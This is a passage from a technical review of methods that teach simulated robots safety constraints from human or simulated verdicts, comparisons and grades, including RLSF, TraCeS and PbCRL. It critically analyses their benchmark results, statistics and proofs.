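The other four benchmark tasks, in which the robot reaches a goal or pushes a box among obstacles, used single-step labels. The robot earned 94% and 89% of the best reward achieved with a known cost on the two Goal tasks, but only about half on the two Push tasks. Average cost stayed within the limit on three tasks and slightly exceeded it on Car Goal, at 41.3 against a limit of 40.

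These tasks needed far more labels. The judge gave about 890 verdicts in total in Point Circle, whereas in Point Goal it labelled every step of about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million steps. A person giving one label per second would need three months without a break to do the same.

Three driving scenarios (a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking against oncoming traffic) also used single-step labels. RLSF's policies violated the constraint about as rarely as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, and much less often than a policy trained only for reward. These results support learning a driving cost from single-step feedback, but they are not evidence that whole-episode judgements would work. Most of the obstacle results have the same limitation, including one of the two tests in which the team reused a learned cost on a robot with a different body.

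A later rerun suggests what happens to the obstacle tasks without step labels. For *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, a group from Tsinghua University and MIT ran RLSF's released code as a comparison for its own method, with five training runs per task. On three speed-limit tasks, RLSF stayed within the limit and earned 79% to 82% of the reward of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. On the obstacle tasks it became far too cautious:

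| Task | Cost limit | RLSF's true cost | RLSF's learned cost | Reward, RLSF | Reward, true cost known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 8.2 | 89.5 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Push | 35 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Button | 40 | 4.3 | 78.0 | −2.0 | 9.0 |

The learned cost stayed far above the limit even when the true cost was well below it, so PPO-Lagrangian kept penalising behaviour that was already acceptable. The group attributes RLSF's overestimate to learning from long segments. The rerun used different cost limits and a different labelling budget, so it is not a strict replication, and the group had an interest in making its own method look good. But the result agrees with the drop in performance that Chirra and colleagues themselves saw with longer segments in Point Goal.

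### TraCeS: twelve tasks with a hidden threshold

Low and colleagues used a more tolerant judge, who accepts runs with up to 25 unsafe steps. Their twelve tasks come in three groups. Four robots run as fast as they can under a speed limit, two kinds of robot circle an area at two difficulty levels, and four robots run along an avenue between boundaries. They trained eight policies per task with different random seeds and tested each on 100 new episodes.

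The table gives the average true cost, which should be at most 25. In the first column, PPO-Lagrangian was trained with the true cost. The baseline is the simple model that learns a cost and a threshold together. The last column comes from runs that used at most 1,000 labelled trajectories during policy training.

| Task | True cost known | Baseline | TraCeS | TraCeS, 1,000 labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
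| PointCircle1 | 21.5 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 23.6 |
| PointCircle2 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 22.1 |
| CarCircle1 | 23.5 | 28.2 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| CarCircle2 | 28.3 | 44.0 | 11.9 | 22.6 |
| Ant | 14.4 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.1 | 99.7 | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Hopper | 29.1 | 284.2 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| Walker2d | 10.3 | 16.7 | 24.1 | 22.6 |
| AntRun | 25.4 | 33.3 | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| BallRun | 17.8 | 35.3 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
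| CarRun | 22.0 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 21.4 |
| DroneRun | 33.2 | 18.1 | 13.6 | 7.8 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all twelve tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded 25 on five, even though it used the true cost. PPO-Lagrangian tends to oscillate around its limit, and CPPO-PID, a steadier algorithm that also used the true cost, exceeded 25 on only one task, so these results don't show that learned costs are better than true ones. TraCeS probably gains some margin from the cautious limit that Jensen's inequality produces.

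The loss in reward was moderate. On eleven tasks, TraCeS earned 79% to 99% as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. On Hopper it earned 54% more, but the runs with the true cost were erratic on that task.

Average cost also varies between training runs. On Walker2d, the eight policies have a mean of 24.1 and a standard deviation of 3.9. If the average costs of such policies are roughly normally distributed, about two in five are above 25, and someone who trains a single policy for a real robot could get one of those.

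The judge labelled between about 2,600 trajectories (BallRun) and 8,800 (CarRun). The baseline received more labelled trajectories on ten tasks and fewer on AntRun and CarRun. Each trajectory had 20 to 50 checkpoint labels, for a total of about 53,000 to 353,000 per task, excluding those used to pretrain the estimator. A person could label every checkpoint in a trajectory at once by marking the moment of the first violation, though that is a different task from judging whether the whole run was acceptable.

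Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with RLSF, which was given the threshold, on eight tasks, and the result depended on the task. TraCeS earned more reward on six of them, though RLSF's average cost exceeded 25 only on CarCircle1. On the other two, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RLSF earned more reward at a much lower cost. On Walker2d, RLSF earned 2,798 at a cost of 0.3, while TraCeS earned 2,211 at a cost of 24.1, but RLSF used nearly three times as many labelled trajectories. Giving TraCeS 10,000 labelled trajectories on Walker2d raised its reward only to 2,329.

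No independent group seems to have published a replication of TraCeS yet.

### Fewer labels and no head start

With at most 1,000 labelled trajectories, TraCeS still kept the average cost below 25 on every task, while the baseline exceeded 25 on ten of the twelve. But TraCeS's reward fell by 25% on Walker2d and by 9% to 16% on six other tasks. On BallRun and CarRun, the two tasks where the baseline stayed within the limit, it was safer than TraCeS and earned at least as much reward.

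The 1,000 trajectories came on top of the pretraining data. On the four tasks where Low and colleagues skipped pretraining, average costs were between 17.7 and 23.5, and reward was lower than in the main results by 2% on CarRun, 8% on Ant, 15% on AntRun and 18% on HalfCheetah. Pretraining therefore seems helpful but not necessary, at least on these tasks. Low and colleagues don't state how many trajectories the judge labelled in these runs, so the test doesn't show how TraCeS performs when labels are scarce from the start.

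With the same budget, choosing the labelled episodes at random raised the average cost above the limit on BallRun and Hopper, but only the BallRun result is clear. The Hopper costs had a standard deviation of 22.7 between training runs, so one or two bad policies could account for the whole difference. Random selection gave the lower cost on three of the four Circle tasks.

Low and colleagues also changed the hidden threshold from 25 to 50 on four tasks. TraCeS adapted, with average costs between 38.9 and 49.9. On Ant, Hopper and AntRun the reward was 13% to 15% lower than in the main results, although a looser limit should allow at least as much reward. Reward rose only on CarRun. Differences in the number of labelled runs between the two experiments may explain part of the drop, but on Ant the numbers were almost the same.

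To check whether the estimator assigns cost to the right steps, the researchers compared its surrogate costs with the true ones. Steps with a true cost of 0 received below-average surrogate costs, and steps close to the moment when the total cost passed 25 received above-average ones. The second result is less impressive on the Run tasks, because labels every five steps had already narrowed the violation down to five steps. On Ant and Walker2d, the labels came every 20 steps, so the estimator had to infer more about where the violation occurred.

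### One label per episode

Spacing the checkpoints further apart is a first step towards a single verdict. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, Low and colleagues increased the interval from 20 steps to 40 and then 100. Ant did not suffer and earned more reward. The average cost on Walker2d rose from 22.6 to 29.6 at 40 steps and 28.0 at 100, and on Hopper from 18.0 to 24.5 and 26.3. HalfCheetah exceeded the limit at 40 steps (28.3) but not at 100 (22.6), which looks like chance variation between training runs. Two of the four tasks exceeded the limit at each of the wider intervals, yet Low and colleagues call the method broadly robust to sparser labels, while conceding that safety and reward can suffer on some tasks.

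The strictest test gave the learner one label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes:

| Task | Average cost | Standard deviation between training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.6 | 6.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 50.8 | 51.6 |
| AntRun | 26.6 | 6.3 |
| CarRun | 6.2 | 8.0 |

The policies met the limit on two of the four tasks. On AntRun they missed it by so little that another eight training runs might well land below it. On HalfCheetah the average was twice the limit, and some policies did far worse than others. A developer with one trained policy and no access to the true cost would not know whether it was one of the worse ones.

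Low and colleagues conclude that terminal labels can still be useful on several tasks, which is fair for Ant and CarRun. On Ant, 5,000 terminal labels worked about as well as 50,000 checkpoint labels on 1,000 episodes. On HalfCheetah, checkpoint labels on 1,000 episodes kept the cost at 21.3, and terminal labels on five times as many episodes did not match that.

RLSF did not have this problem with one label per episode on its own version of HalfCheetah. However, its judge rejected a run for any unsafe step, whereas TraCeS had to learn from its labels that its judge allowed 25 unsafe steps. These results suggest that one label per episode works better when the judge's rule is simple, though the methods and speed limits also differed.

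### Wrong labels

Low and colleagues simulated an unreliable judge by flipping each checkpoint label with a fixed probability, both during and after pretraining. The table shows the average cost with 1,000 labelled trajectories.

| Wrong labels | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 5% | 15.9 | 33.9 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| 10% | 24.4 | 27.3 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
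| 20% | 17.2 | 49.0 | 25.8 | 27.4 |

The paper describes costs as near or below the limit in all tasks with up to 10% wrong labels, but Hopper's cost was a third above the limit with only 5% wrong. With 20% wrong, Hopper's cost was almost twice the limit, and two of the other three tasks slightly exceeded it. Hopper's cost was lower at 10% than at 5%, but it varied so much between training runs that this dip probably means nothing. Its cost ended above 25 at all three noise levels.

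They also argue that noise makes the method more cautious, because a less certain estimator widens the gap in Jensen's inequality. The AntRun and CarRun results fit this up to 10% noise, with lower costs and less reward. But caution in the averaging step doesn't help when the estimator has learned the wrong boundary. At 20% noise, AntRun's cost rose even though it lost 37% of its reward.

Random flips are also easy to handle when each run has many labels. At a 5% error rate, a run with 50 checkpoints has 2.5 wrong labels on average, but the labels on either side usually contradict them. A single verdict per run has no neighbouring labels to check it against. If 2% of runs contain a violation and the judge errs on 5% of all runs, about 72% of rejections are mistakes. Low and colleagues did not test wrong labels in combination with terminal-only labels, and independent flips don't represent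 a person who keeps making the same mistake.

### Why an average cost below 25 is not enough

A policy can meet the benchmark's limit on average cost and still miss the 90% acceptability rate that TraCeS trains for. For example, a policy with a cost of 30 in 80% of its runs and 0 in the rest averages 24, which meets the limit, but the judge rejects 80% of its runs. Conversely, a policy with a cost of 10 in 95% of its runs and 400 in the rest averages 29.5, which exceeds the limit, but the judge accepts 95% of its runs.

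The average does set a limit on how bad things can be. Every step costs 0 or 1, so a rejected run has a cost of at least 26, and

$$\text{share of rejected runs} \leq \frac{\text{average cost}}{26}$$

Guaranteeing 90% acceptance this way would require an average of at most 2.6. The lowest average for TraCeS in the main results is 11.3, which guarantees only 57% acceptance. Its average on BallRun is 24.7, which guarantees 5% acceptance.

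The true rates could be much better than these guarantees. A policy that sees the estimator's summary could use most of its allowance in every run and then stop, which would give an average just under 25 and almost no rejections. But the published averages are also consistent with costs that scatter around 24.7, with nearly half the runs over the limit.

Skewed costs make the average even less informative, because a few very high-cost runs can dominate it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, the Tsinghua and MIT group plotted the costs of 5,000 runs on the Goal task and found a long tail of such runs. They explain the tail by cascades, in which a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into trouble again soon.

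RLSF's results have a similar gap. Chirra and colleagues report the percentage of unsafe steps and treat anything below 1% as equally safe. HalfCheetah's 0.06% is an average of 0.6 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run. That could mean that 60% of runs had one unsafe step each and the judge would reject all of them, or that one run in a hundred had 60 unsafe steps.

Low and colleagues did not report what share of a random sample of the trained policy's episodes the judge accepts. They could have done so without further experiments, because they already ran 100 test episodes per policy and knew the true cost of each. Twenty-nine randomly sampled episodes without a rejection are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a policy's acceptability rate exceeds 90%. With 100 episodes, the judge can reject up to four and the conclusion still holds.

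### The human study

Low and colleagues did report the share of acceptable runs for the human study, in which the annotator rejected a run if HalfCheetah fell. For each method, they trained three policies, each on 100 labelled trajectories. The annotator then judged ten new runs per policy without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Runs without a fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
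| TraCeS | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 49% to 81% |
| RLSF | 15 of 30 (50.0%) | 33% to 67% |
| Baseline | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 19% to 51% |

The intervals, calculated here by Wilson's method, treat the 30 runs as independent. The intervals for TraCeS and RLSF overlap widely. TraCeS did better by 17 percentage points, but the interval for that difference runs from −8 to 39, so RLSF could be the better method. TraCeS does look better than the baseline on this calculation, by 33 points, with an interval from 8 to 53.

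Even these intervals are too narrow, because ten runs of one policy tend to resemble each other. Only one set of results per method fits the reported averages and standard deviations: the three TraCeS policies had 9, 6 and 5 runs without a fall, the RLSF policies 6, 5 and 4, and the baseline policies 7, 2 and 1. TraCeS's lead over RLSF comes largely from one good policy out of three, and the baseline's best policy did better than the other two TraCeS policies.

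Low and colleagues take the study as a sign of robustness to sparse and noisy human feedback. The feedback was sparse, but they did not measure how noisy it was, and a fall is among the easiest safety violations to recognise. A program could also detect a fall, so the task doesn't test the kind of implicit constraint that needs a human judge. The study does show that 100 human verdicts per policy can teach a simulated robot something about staying upright. The resulting rate was 67%, still far below the 90% required in the main experiments, and the interval excludes 90%.

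A difference of this size would take about 130 test runs per method to detect reliably, if the runs were independent. Training and testing additional policies would help more than running the same three again.

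## Comparisons, grades and errors in human judgement

People who watch complete runs can accept or reject each one, grade it on a scale, or say which of two runs was safer. Grades and comparisons can be more informative than accept-or-reject verdicts when nearly every run passes. If 1% of runs contain a violation, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits of information, while a comparison of two acceptable runs can carry up to one bit if the judge can tell which came closer to a violation. Each kind of judgement also omits some information, and people can make errors in any of them.

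### Comparing two runs

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every run a total cost $\hat{C}$ and predicts how often a judge will call run A safer than run B:

$$\Pr(A \text{ safer than } B) = \sigma\big(\hat{C}(B) - \hat{C}(A)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. If runs A, B and C have costs of 1, 2 and 4, the judge calls A safer than B 73% of the time, B safer than C 88% of the time, and A safer than C 95% of the time. The learner looks for the costs that make the recorded choices most probable.

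Costs of 21, 22 and 24 give exactly the same percentages as the original costs. If the limit is 3, A and B are acceptable under the original costs, but all three runs are unacceptable under the higher ones. Collecting more comparisons can't show which set of costs is correct, because both sets give the same percentages.

PbCRL, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, therefore also uses an accept-or-reject label for each run. With the limit fixed at 0, the predicted probability of acceptance is $\sigma(-\hat{C})$. If the judge accepts B and rejects C, costs of −2, −1 and 1 for A, B and C fit both the comparisons and the labels.

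The differences between costs are harder to learn than their order. If a judge prefers A to B 73% of the time, the choices imply a difference of 1. If a judge always picks the safer run, the choices reveal only the order, because a larger difference always fits them better. A program that chooses using the true cost also always picks the safer run, unless researchers add noise.

### When a few runs are very costly

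The Tsinghua and MIT group behind PbCRL argues that this gap makes the standard Bradley–Terry model unsafe when costs have a long tail, as on the Goal task. The group found that the standard model tends to learn a roughly symmetric spread of costs instead, and therefore underestimates the average. A made-up example shows how this can happen, with a limit of 25 on the true cost:

| Run | True cost | Learned cost |
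|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −4 |
| Second | 10 | −3 |
| Third | 15 | −2 |
| Fourth | 20 | −1 |
| Fifth | 200 | 1 |
| Average | 50 | −1.8 |

The learned costs are in the right order, and each is on the correct side of 0. But the true average cost is twice the limit, while the learned average is below 0, so PPO-Lagrangian would not make the policy more careful.

PbCRL's remedy is a margin $\delta$, called a dead zone. Training pushes the cost of a rejected run above $\delta$ instead of just above 0. When that cost has reached 1, the strength of the push is 0.27 without the margin and 0.5 with $\delta = 1$, so the margin keeps the cost rising for longer.

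The group proves that the margin raises the cost of every rejected run, and concludes that the learned costs have a heavier tail. The proof treats each run's cost as a separate number, whereas a neural network has to fit all runs at once. It also shows only that the costs of rejected runs rise, not that they spread out as the true costs do. In the example, a margin of 1 might raise the fifth cost from 1 to 2, which would bring the average to −1.6. The fifth cost would have to exceed 10 before the average rose above 0.

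The right margin therefore depends on the scale of the costs, which can't be inferred from a consistent judge's answers. On the Goal task, where the limit is 20, the trained policy's true cost was 28.1 without a margin, 27.5 with a margin of 0.1, 18.5 with a margin of 1 and 16.5 with a margin of 2. The group could see that a margin of 1 worked well because they had access to the true cost.

PbCRL also adjusts the margin during training to match the predicted share of rejected runs to the share in the judge's latest labels. The formula in the paper doesn't contain the margin, so it is unclear how the program computes the adjustment. Matching the share doesn't fix the average either. In the example, the judge and the learned costs both reject one run in five, yet the average is still wrong.

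The table compares PbCRL with the standard Bradley–Terry model, using the same kinds of labels for both. Each figure is an average over five training runs. The last column shows the reward of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost.

| Task | Cost limit | Cost, PbCRL | Cost, standard model | Reward, PbCRL | Reward, standard model | Reward, true cost known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 2,367 | 2,494 | 2,619 |
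| Walker2d | 5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 2,659 | 2,807 | 3,057 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5,247 | 5,948 | 5,876 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| Push | 35 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Button | 40 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

PbCRL met the limit on all six tasks, while the standard model exceeded it on five, including Goal, where it was 35% over. On five tasks, PbCRL earned at least 87% of the reward available when the cost is known, but it earned only 67% on Push.

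On Button, the standard model classified runs more accurately than PbCRL (82% against 80%), but its policy exceeded the cost limit by 27%. A developer who compared the two only on how well they predicted verdicts would have chosen the less safe policy.

Part of PbCRL's advantage may come from something other than the tail. On Goal, the distance between the learned and true cost distributions was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the standard model. In a simulated driving task with a blocked road, the distances were almost equal, at 5.9 and 6.0, but only the standard model exceeded the cost limit.

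PbCRL used 18,000 of its 20,000 queries per task on recorded runs before policy training began. Without the 2,000 later queries, its cost ended slightly above the limit on both tasks where this was tested, at 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push. The recorded runs came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, which elsewhere in the paper trains on the true cost. Someone whose robot has no known cost would need another source of both safe and unsafe runs.

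The argument about heavy tails matters when the requirement limits the average cost. If the requirement is an acceptability rate, as in TraCeS, the policy in the made-up example passes 80% of the time whether the fifth run costs 30 or 200. This is a weakness of verdicts if a cost of 30 means a scratched wall and 200 means an injured bystander.

### Grading runs

A grade can record such differences in severity. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, let the judge give each episode a score from 0 to $K-1$. They model the score as random:

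$$\Pr(y = i \mid \tau) = \frac{\exp\big(w_i^\top \phi(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \exp\big(w_j^\top \phi(\tau)\big)}$$

$\phi(\tau)$ is a list of numbers that summarises the trajectory, as in the model of Chatterji and colleagues. Each grade $i$ now has its own list of weights $w_i$. With two grades, the formula reduces to the logistic model for verdicts.

Grades help most when violations are rare. Suppose 80% of runs are clean, 15% raise slight doubts, 4% are near misses and 1% contain a violation. A consistent four-level grade then carries 0.92 bits per run, more than eleven times as much as a yes-or-no verdict on whether the run contained a violation. The learner can also learn about near misses before it has seen many accidents.

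Elahi and colleagues prove that, if the learner already knows how actions change the state, regret with grades grows like $\sqrt{N}$, the same rate as with verdicts. Their bound also grows with the number of grades and exponentially with the size of the weights, so the proof doesn't show that grades make learning faster.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that a certain matrix is invertible, but the matrix never is, because adding the same list of numbers to every grade's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the same way, adding 20 to every cost in the Bradley–Terry model doesn't change its probabilities. Fixing one grade's weights at zero would remove the ambiguity in the grade weights. Elahi and colleagues suggest a regularised estimate for cases where the matrix isn't invertible, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

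In the test of the method, an agent has 50 steps on an 8-by-8 grid to collect three coins and reach a goal without ending up in a dangerous square. It gets the lowest grade for ending in a dangerous square, a higher grade for each coin it collects, and the highest for collecting all the coins and reaching the goal. Over 6,000 simulated episodes, the agent learned a good policy with four grades and with six. The main experiments don't compare these grades with a binary verdict, so they don't measure what the extra grades add.

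This scale mixes safety with success, and the learner maximises the average grade. On a scale from 0 to 3, a policy that always earns a 2 averages 2. A policy that earns a 3 in 80% of runs and ends in danger in the other 20%, earning a 0, averages 2.4, so maximising the average selects the second policy. A safety grade should therefore cover only safety, with a separate reward for the task. The designer also has to decide which grades are acceptable.

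The model also does not use the order of the grades. Grades 2 and 3 count as no more alike than grades 0 and 3, although people tend to confuse neighbouring grades. With four grades and the seven trajectory features used in the grid world, the model has 28 learned weights.

### Raters with different aims

Labels from a large group of people can reflect many goals. One person may prefer a fast robot and another a slow one, while both dislike collisions. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, by two researchers at the University of Utah, describes a way to identify the shared dislike without knowing what each person wants.

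The Utah researchers assume that a rater's score for a step has two parts. One is a personal reward, which varies between raters. The other is a penalty $K$ for any unsafe step, which is the same for everyone. (This $K$ is unrelated to the number of grades.) If the penalty is large enough, every rater prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. It is certain to be large enough when

$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|$$

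where $L$ is the number of steps in a run and $r_{\text{user}}$ is the personal reward per step.

The simplest approach is to pool all the comparisons and fit one Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited data, that model ranks runs by how many other runs each one beats, averaged over the raters. Suppose the runs are a slow safe run, a fast safe run and a crash, and ten raters prefer slow driving for every one who prefers fast driving. The slow run beats 1.91 others on average, the fast run 1.09 and the crash none.

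The pooled model gives low scores to crashes, but it also scores slow driving above fast driving. A developer who adds this score to the reward for an urgent delivery has to choose a weight. If the weight is too small, the robot ignores safety, and if it is too large, the robot drives slowly because most raters preferred slow driving.

The Utah method avoids adding the scores together:

1. A network called an encoder reads 16 comparisons by the same rater and summarises that rater's apparent aim in four numbers.
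2. The program trains a policy that takes the four numbers as an extra input and behaves as such a rater would like. Each setting of the numbers gives a different skill, such as driving slowly or driving fast.
3. For a new task, the program freezes the skills and trains a second policy, which chooses a skill at every step. This policy maximises only the task reward, with a penalty for choosing settings that are unusual in the training data.

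The robot should stay safe because every skill avoids what all the raters dislike. The researchers prove this for optimal skills. In practice, one skill may take over in a situation that only another skill would have led to, such as high speed near a wall, and may have had little training there.

They tested two versions on six simulated tasks, using recorded data. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a method that knows the true safety penalty scores 1, the two versions averaged 0.93 and 0.92. Their violations averaged 3% and 2% of those of a policy trained only for the task. Pooling the comparisons and giving the result a weight of one half scored 0.82, with violations at 5%. When one simulated rater supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, the new method's average results changed by less than 0.02, while pooling, averaged over different weights, lost at least 0.1.

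A large percentage reduction can still leave many unacceptable runs. In the Reach task, where a ball has to find a target among hazards, the two versions averaged 0.4 and 0.2 violations per run, compared with 2.2 for the policy trained only for the task. If no run had more than one violation, a judge would reject 40% of the first version's runs and 20% of the second's.

The simulated raters used a penalty of 10, well below the minimum the theorem requires. In the Run task, comparisons covered 64 steps and the personal reward was at most 1 per step, so the theorem's condition requires a penalty above 128. A rater could therefore prefer a segment with an unsafe step if the segment earned enough personal reward. The method still kept violations at zero on that task, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

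The number of comparisons is a bigger obstacle. Each simulated rater made 80,000, for a total of 160,000 or 320,000 per task. The raters also all judged the same pairs, whereas people in a real crowd usually see different runs. When the researchers gave each rater separate pairs, violations rose from 2% to 3% for one version and from 2% to 10% for the other, which they describe as a slight degradation.

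The method also needs to know which comparisons come from the same person. When each set contained fewer comparisons but the total stayed the same, safety became much worse. The researchers explain that a small set may contain two unsafe runs and no safe one, so the encoder wrongly treats a preference for the lesser violation as a personal aim.

A hazard that only some raters recognise poses a similar problem. If one experienced technician rejects runs that strain a cable and nobody else notices the strain, the rejection looks like personal taste. The second policy can then choose the skills of raters who missed it. The researchers acknowledge that their approach depends on a shared view of safety, which may not exist in practice.

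### Near misses

A judge can also be wrong because a risky run happened to end well. Suppose overtaking on a blind bend causes a collision once in 20 attempts. A judge who looks only at the outcome accepts 19 of the 20 runs, while one who looks at the decision to overtake rejects all of them.

The first judge's labels are correct about what happened, and a learner can estimate the risk if it has enough of them. But it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. If the manoeuvre goes wrong once in a thousand attempts, it takes about 3,000. The second judge can warn the learner after one attempt, without any collision.

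Outcome labels also change what a requirement means. If 90% of runs must be acceptable, a policy that overtakes on one blind bend per run passes if 95% of its runs end without a collision. RLSF would classify the moment when the car pulls out as safe, since at least 95% of the runs that contain it are acceptable, and would classify only the collision itself as unsafe.

Judging by outcome can also be too harsh. If another driver hits a self-driving car waiting at a red light, a judge may reject the run even though the policy did nothing wrong. The learner might then treat stopping at red lights as dangerous.

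Instructions should therefore specify whether the judge is to assess harm or risk. A separate grade for near misses would record both harm and risk, and a comparison lets the judge rank a near miss below a clean run even if both are acceptable. The usual benchmarks can't be used to measure how much it helps to distinguish near misses from clean runs. In the navigation tasks used to test PbCRL, for example, the program adds a cost only when the robot hits something, so passing within a millimetre of an obstacle counts as perfectly safe.

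### What the camera doesn't show

A robot hand that stops between the camera and a cup can look as if it is holding the cup. When the camera angle hides a hazard in this way, training can make the problem worse.

Suppose a robot arm can reach a shelf by two routes. On the open route, it hits something in 2% of runs, and the judge sees every collision. On the other route, the arm blocks the camera's view of its elbow. The elbow scrapes the shelf in 30% of runs, but the judge notices only one scrape in thirty. The judge therefore accepts 98% of runs on the open route and 99% on the hidden one.

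A learner that maximises acceptance chooses the hidden route. Collisions become 15 times as common, while the acceptance rate appears to improve. More labels from the same camera only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer. Adding raters doesn't help either if they all watch the same recording, because they miss the same scrapes.

A second camera or a contact sensor would deal with this case. Where full coverage is impossible, the judge could have a third answer, "can't tell", which the learner treats as a rejection. The robot then has a reason to stay in view, although it also gives up hidden routes that are safe. Evaluators could also inspect a few randomly chosen runs more thoroughly. If 30% of runs involve a scrape, nine such runs have a 96% chance of including at least one scrape.

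### Random errors, drift and disagreement

Researchers usually test for human error by corrupting some of a program's labels at random, as Low and colleagues did with TraCeS. The Tsinghua and MIT group did the same with PbCRL's comparisons and measured how far the learned costs were from the true ones on the Goal task:

| Corrupted labels | Distance, PbCRL | Distance, standard model |
|---|---|---|
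| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

With 10% of the labels corrupted, PbCRL's distance more than doubled but was still shorter than the standard model's. At 30%, it was no longer shorter. The group reports only the distances for this test, so it is unclear at what error rate the trained robot would become unsafe.

In the grid world of Elahi and colleagues, replacing some grades with random ones slowed learning. Reversing comparisons in the Utah experiments was more worrying because it increased violations but hardly changed task reward, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed the increase.

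People often err more in one direction than the other. In the morning, a judge may reject runs with more than 25 unsafe steps, but in the afternoon, when tired, reject only those with more than 35. Runs with 26 to 35 unsafe steps are then rejected in the morning and accepted in the afternoon, and the learner's limit ends up between 25 and 35.

Following the latest labels doesn't necessarily improve a learner. PbCRL compares its predicted share of rejections with the judge's recent share. If a tired judge starts accepting more episodes, PbCRL will reduce its margin as if it had been overestimating the risk. It can't distinguish fatigue from a judge changing their mind for a good reason.

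A developer can check a judge for drift by mixing earlier runs into the queue without telling the judge. If the judge changes 5 of 50 verdicts, the estimated inconsistency rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 21%. The repeated runs should include many borderline cases, because almost any judge will accept a clean run both times.

A high rate of agreement between judges can be misleading when rejections are rare. Suppose two people watch the same 1,000 runs and each rejects 20, but only ten of the runs they reject are the same. They agree on 98% of all runs, but on only half of each other's rejections. If each had rejected 20 runs at random, they would still have agreed on about 96% of the runs.

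Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these two judges it is 0.49.

All the robot experiments with comparisons, grades and crowds described here used programs as raters, so they don't show how often people agree. Low and colleagues' human study had only one annotator, so it couldn't measure agreement either.

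When judges disagree, the developer has to choose how to combine their verdicts, and that choice changes the safety requirement. In the example, rejecting a run if either judge objects gives 30 rejections, while requiring both to object gives 10. A majority vote among three judges cuts an error rate of 5% to 0.7%, but only if their errors are independent.

When any one judge can reject a run, a hazard that only one of them recognises still leads to rejection, but so does a single judge's false alarm. If five judges each wrongly reject 2% of acceptable runs, independently of each other, the group rejects 9.6% of them. With a required acceptability rate of 90%, those false alarms alone would account for almost all of the 10% of runs that may be rejected.

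## What constraint the trained model encodes

Someone who has trained a robot on a judge's verdicts may want to know what limit it now keeps to, perhaps to reuse that limit on another robot or explain it to a safety inspector. "Constraint" could then mean any of five things. Suppose the judge watches a cart drive towards a wall and accepts runs with at most two bumps:

| Term | In this example |
|---|---|
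| Labelling rule | Accept a run with at most two bumps, otherwise reject it |
| Per-step cost | 1 for each bump, otherwise 0 |
| Threshold | 2 |
| Failure set | All states in which the cart is hitting the wall |
| Backward reachable tube | The failure set, plus all states in which the cart can no longer avoid the wall |

The tube depends on the cart's speed and brakes. If the brakes slow the cart by 1 m/s every second, it needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. At that speed, every position less than 2 m from the wall is in the tube. Changing the brakes doesn't change the failure set.

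The labels depend only on the labelling rule. Very different costs and thresholds can fit them equally well.

### Many costs fit the same verdicts

If the judge accepts runs whose total cost is at most $b$, the following change leaves the verdict on every run of $T$ steps as it was:

$$C_t \to C_t + \frac{k}{T}, \qquad b \to b + k$$

Every run's total and the threshold both rise by $k$. With $k = 10$ and $T = 100$, the cart incurs a cost of 0.1 per step plus 1 per bump, and the threshold is 12. This cost and the original one imply the same verdict on every complete 100-step run.

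The two costs give different results when the length of a run changes. A cart that never touches the wall has a new cost of 20 over 200 steps and fails. Over 50 steps, the new cost without any bumps is only 5, so a cart can hit the wall up to seven times and still pass. Checkpoint labels would expose the problem, because the judge would reject a 50-step prefix with three bumps, which the new cost allows.

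Multiplying all costs and the threshold by the same positive number also changes no verdict. Moving a cost between two steps that always occur together changes no verdict either. If late braking always leads to a bump, a cost of 1 for late braking fits the labels just as well as a cost of 1 for the bump.

TraCeS has no free constant, because an accepted run must have a total surrogate cost near 0. The timing of the costs and the total for a rejected run can still vary. For the simulated robot Walker2d, Low and colleagues plotted the predicted probability of acceptance against the true total cost. The probability was high below the threshold of 25 and fell rapidly above it, with more scatter near the threshold. This makes the estimator good at predicting verdicts, but it does not measure danger. The judge rejects a run with a cost of 60 and one with a cost of 600 alike, so its verdicts don't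 train the estimator to rank them.

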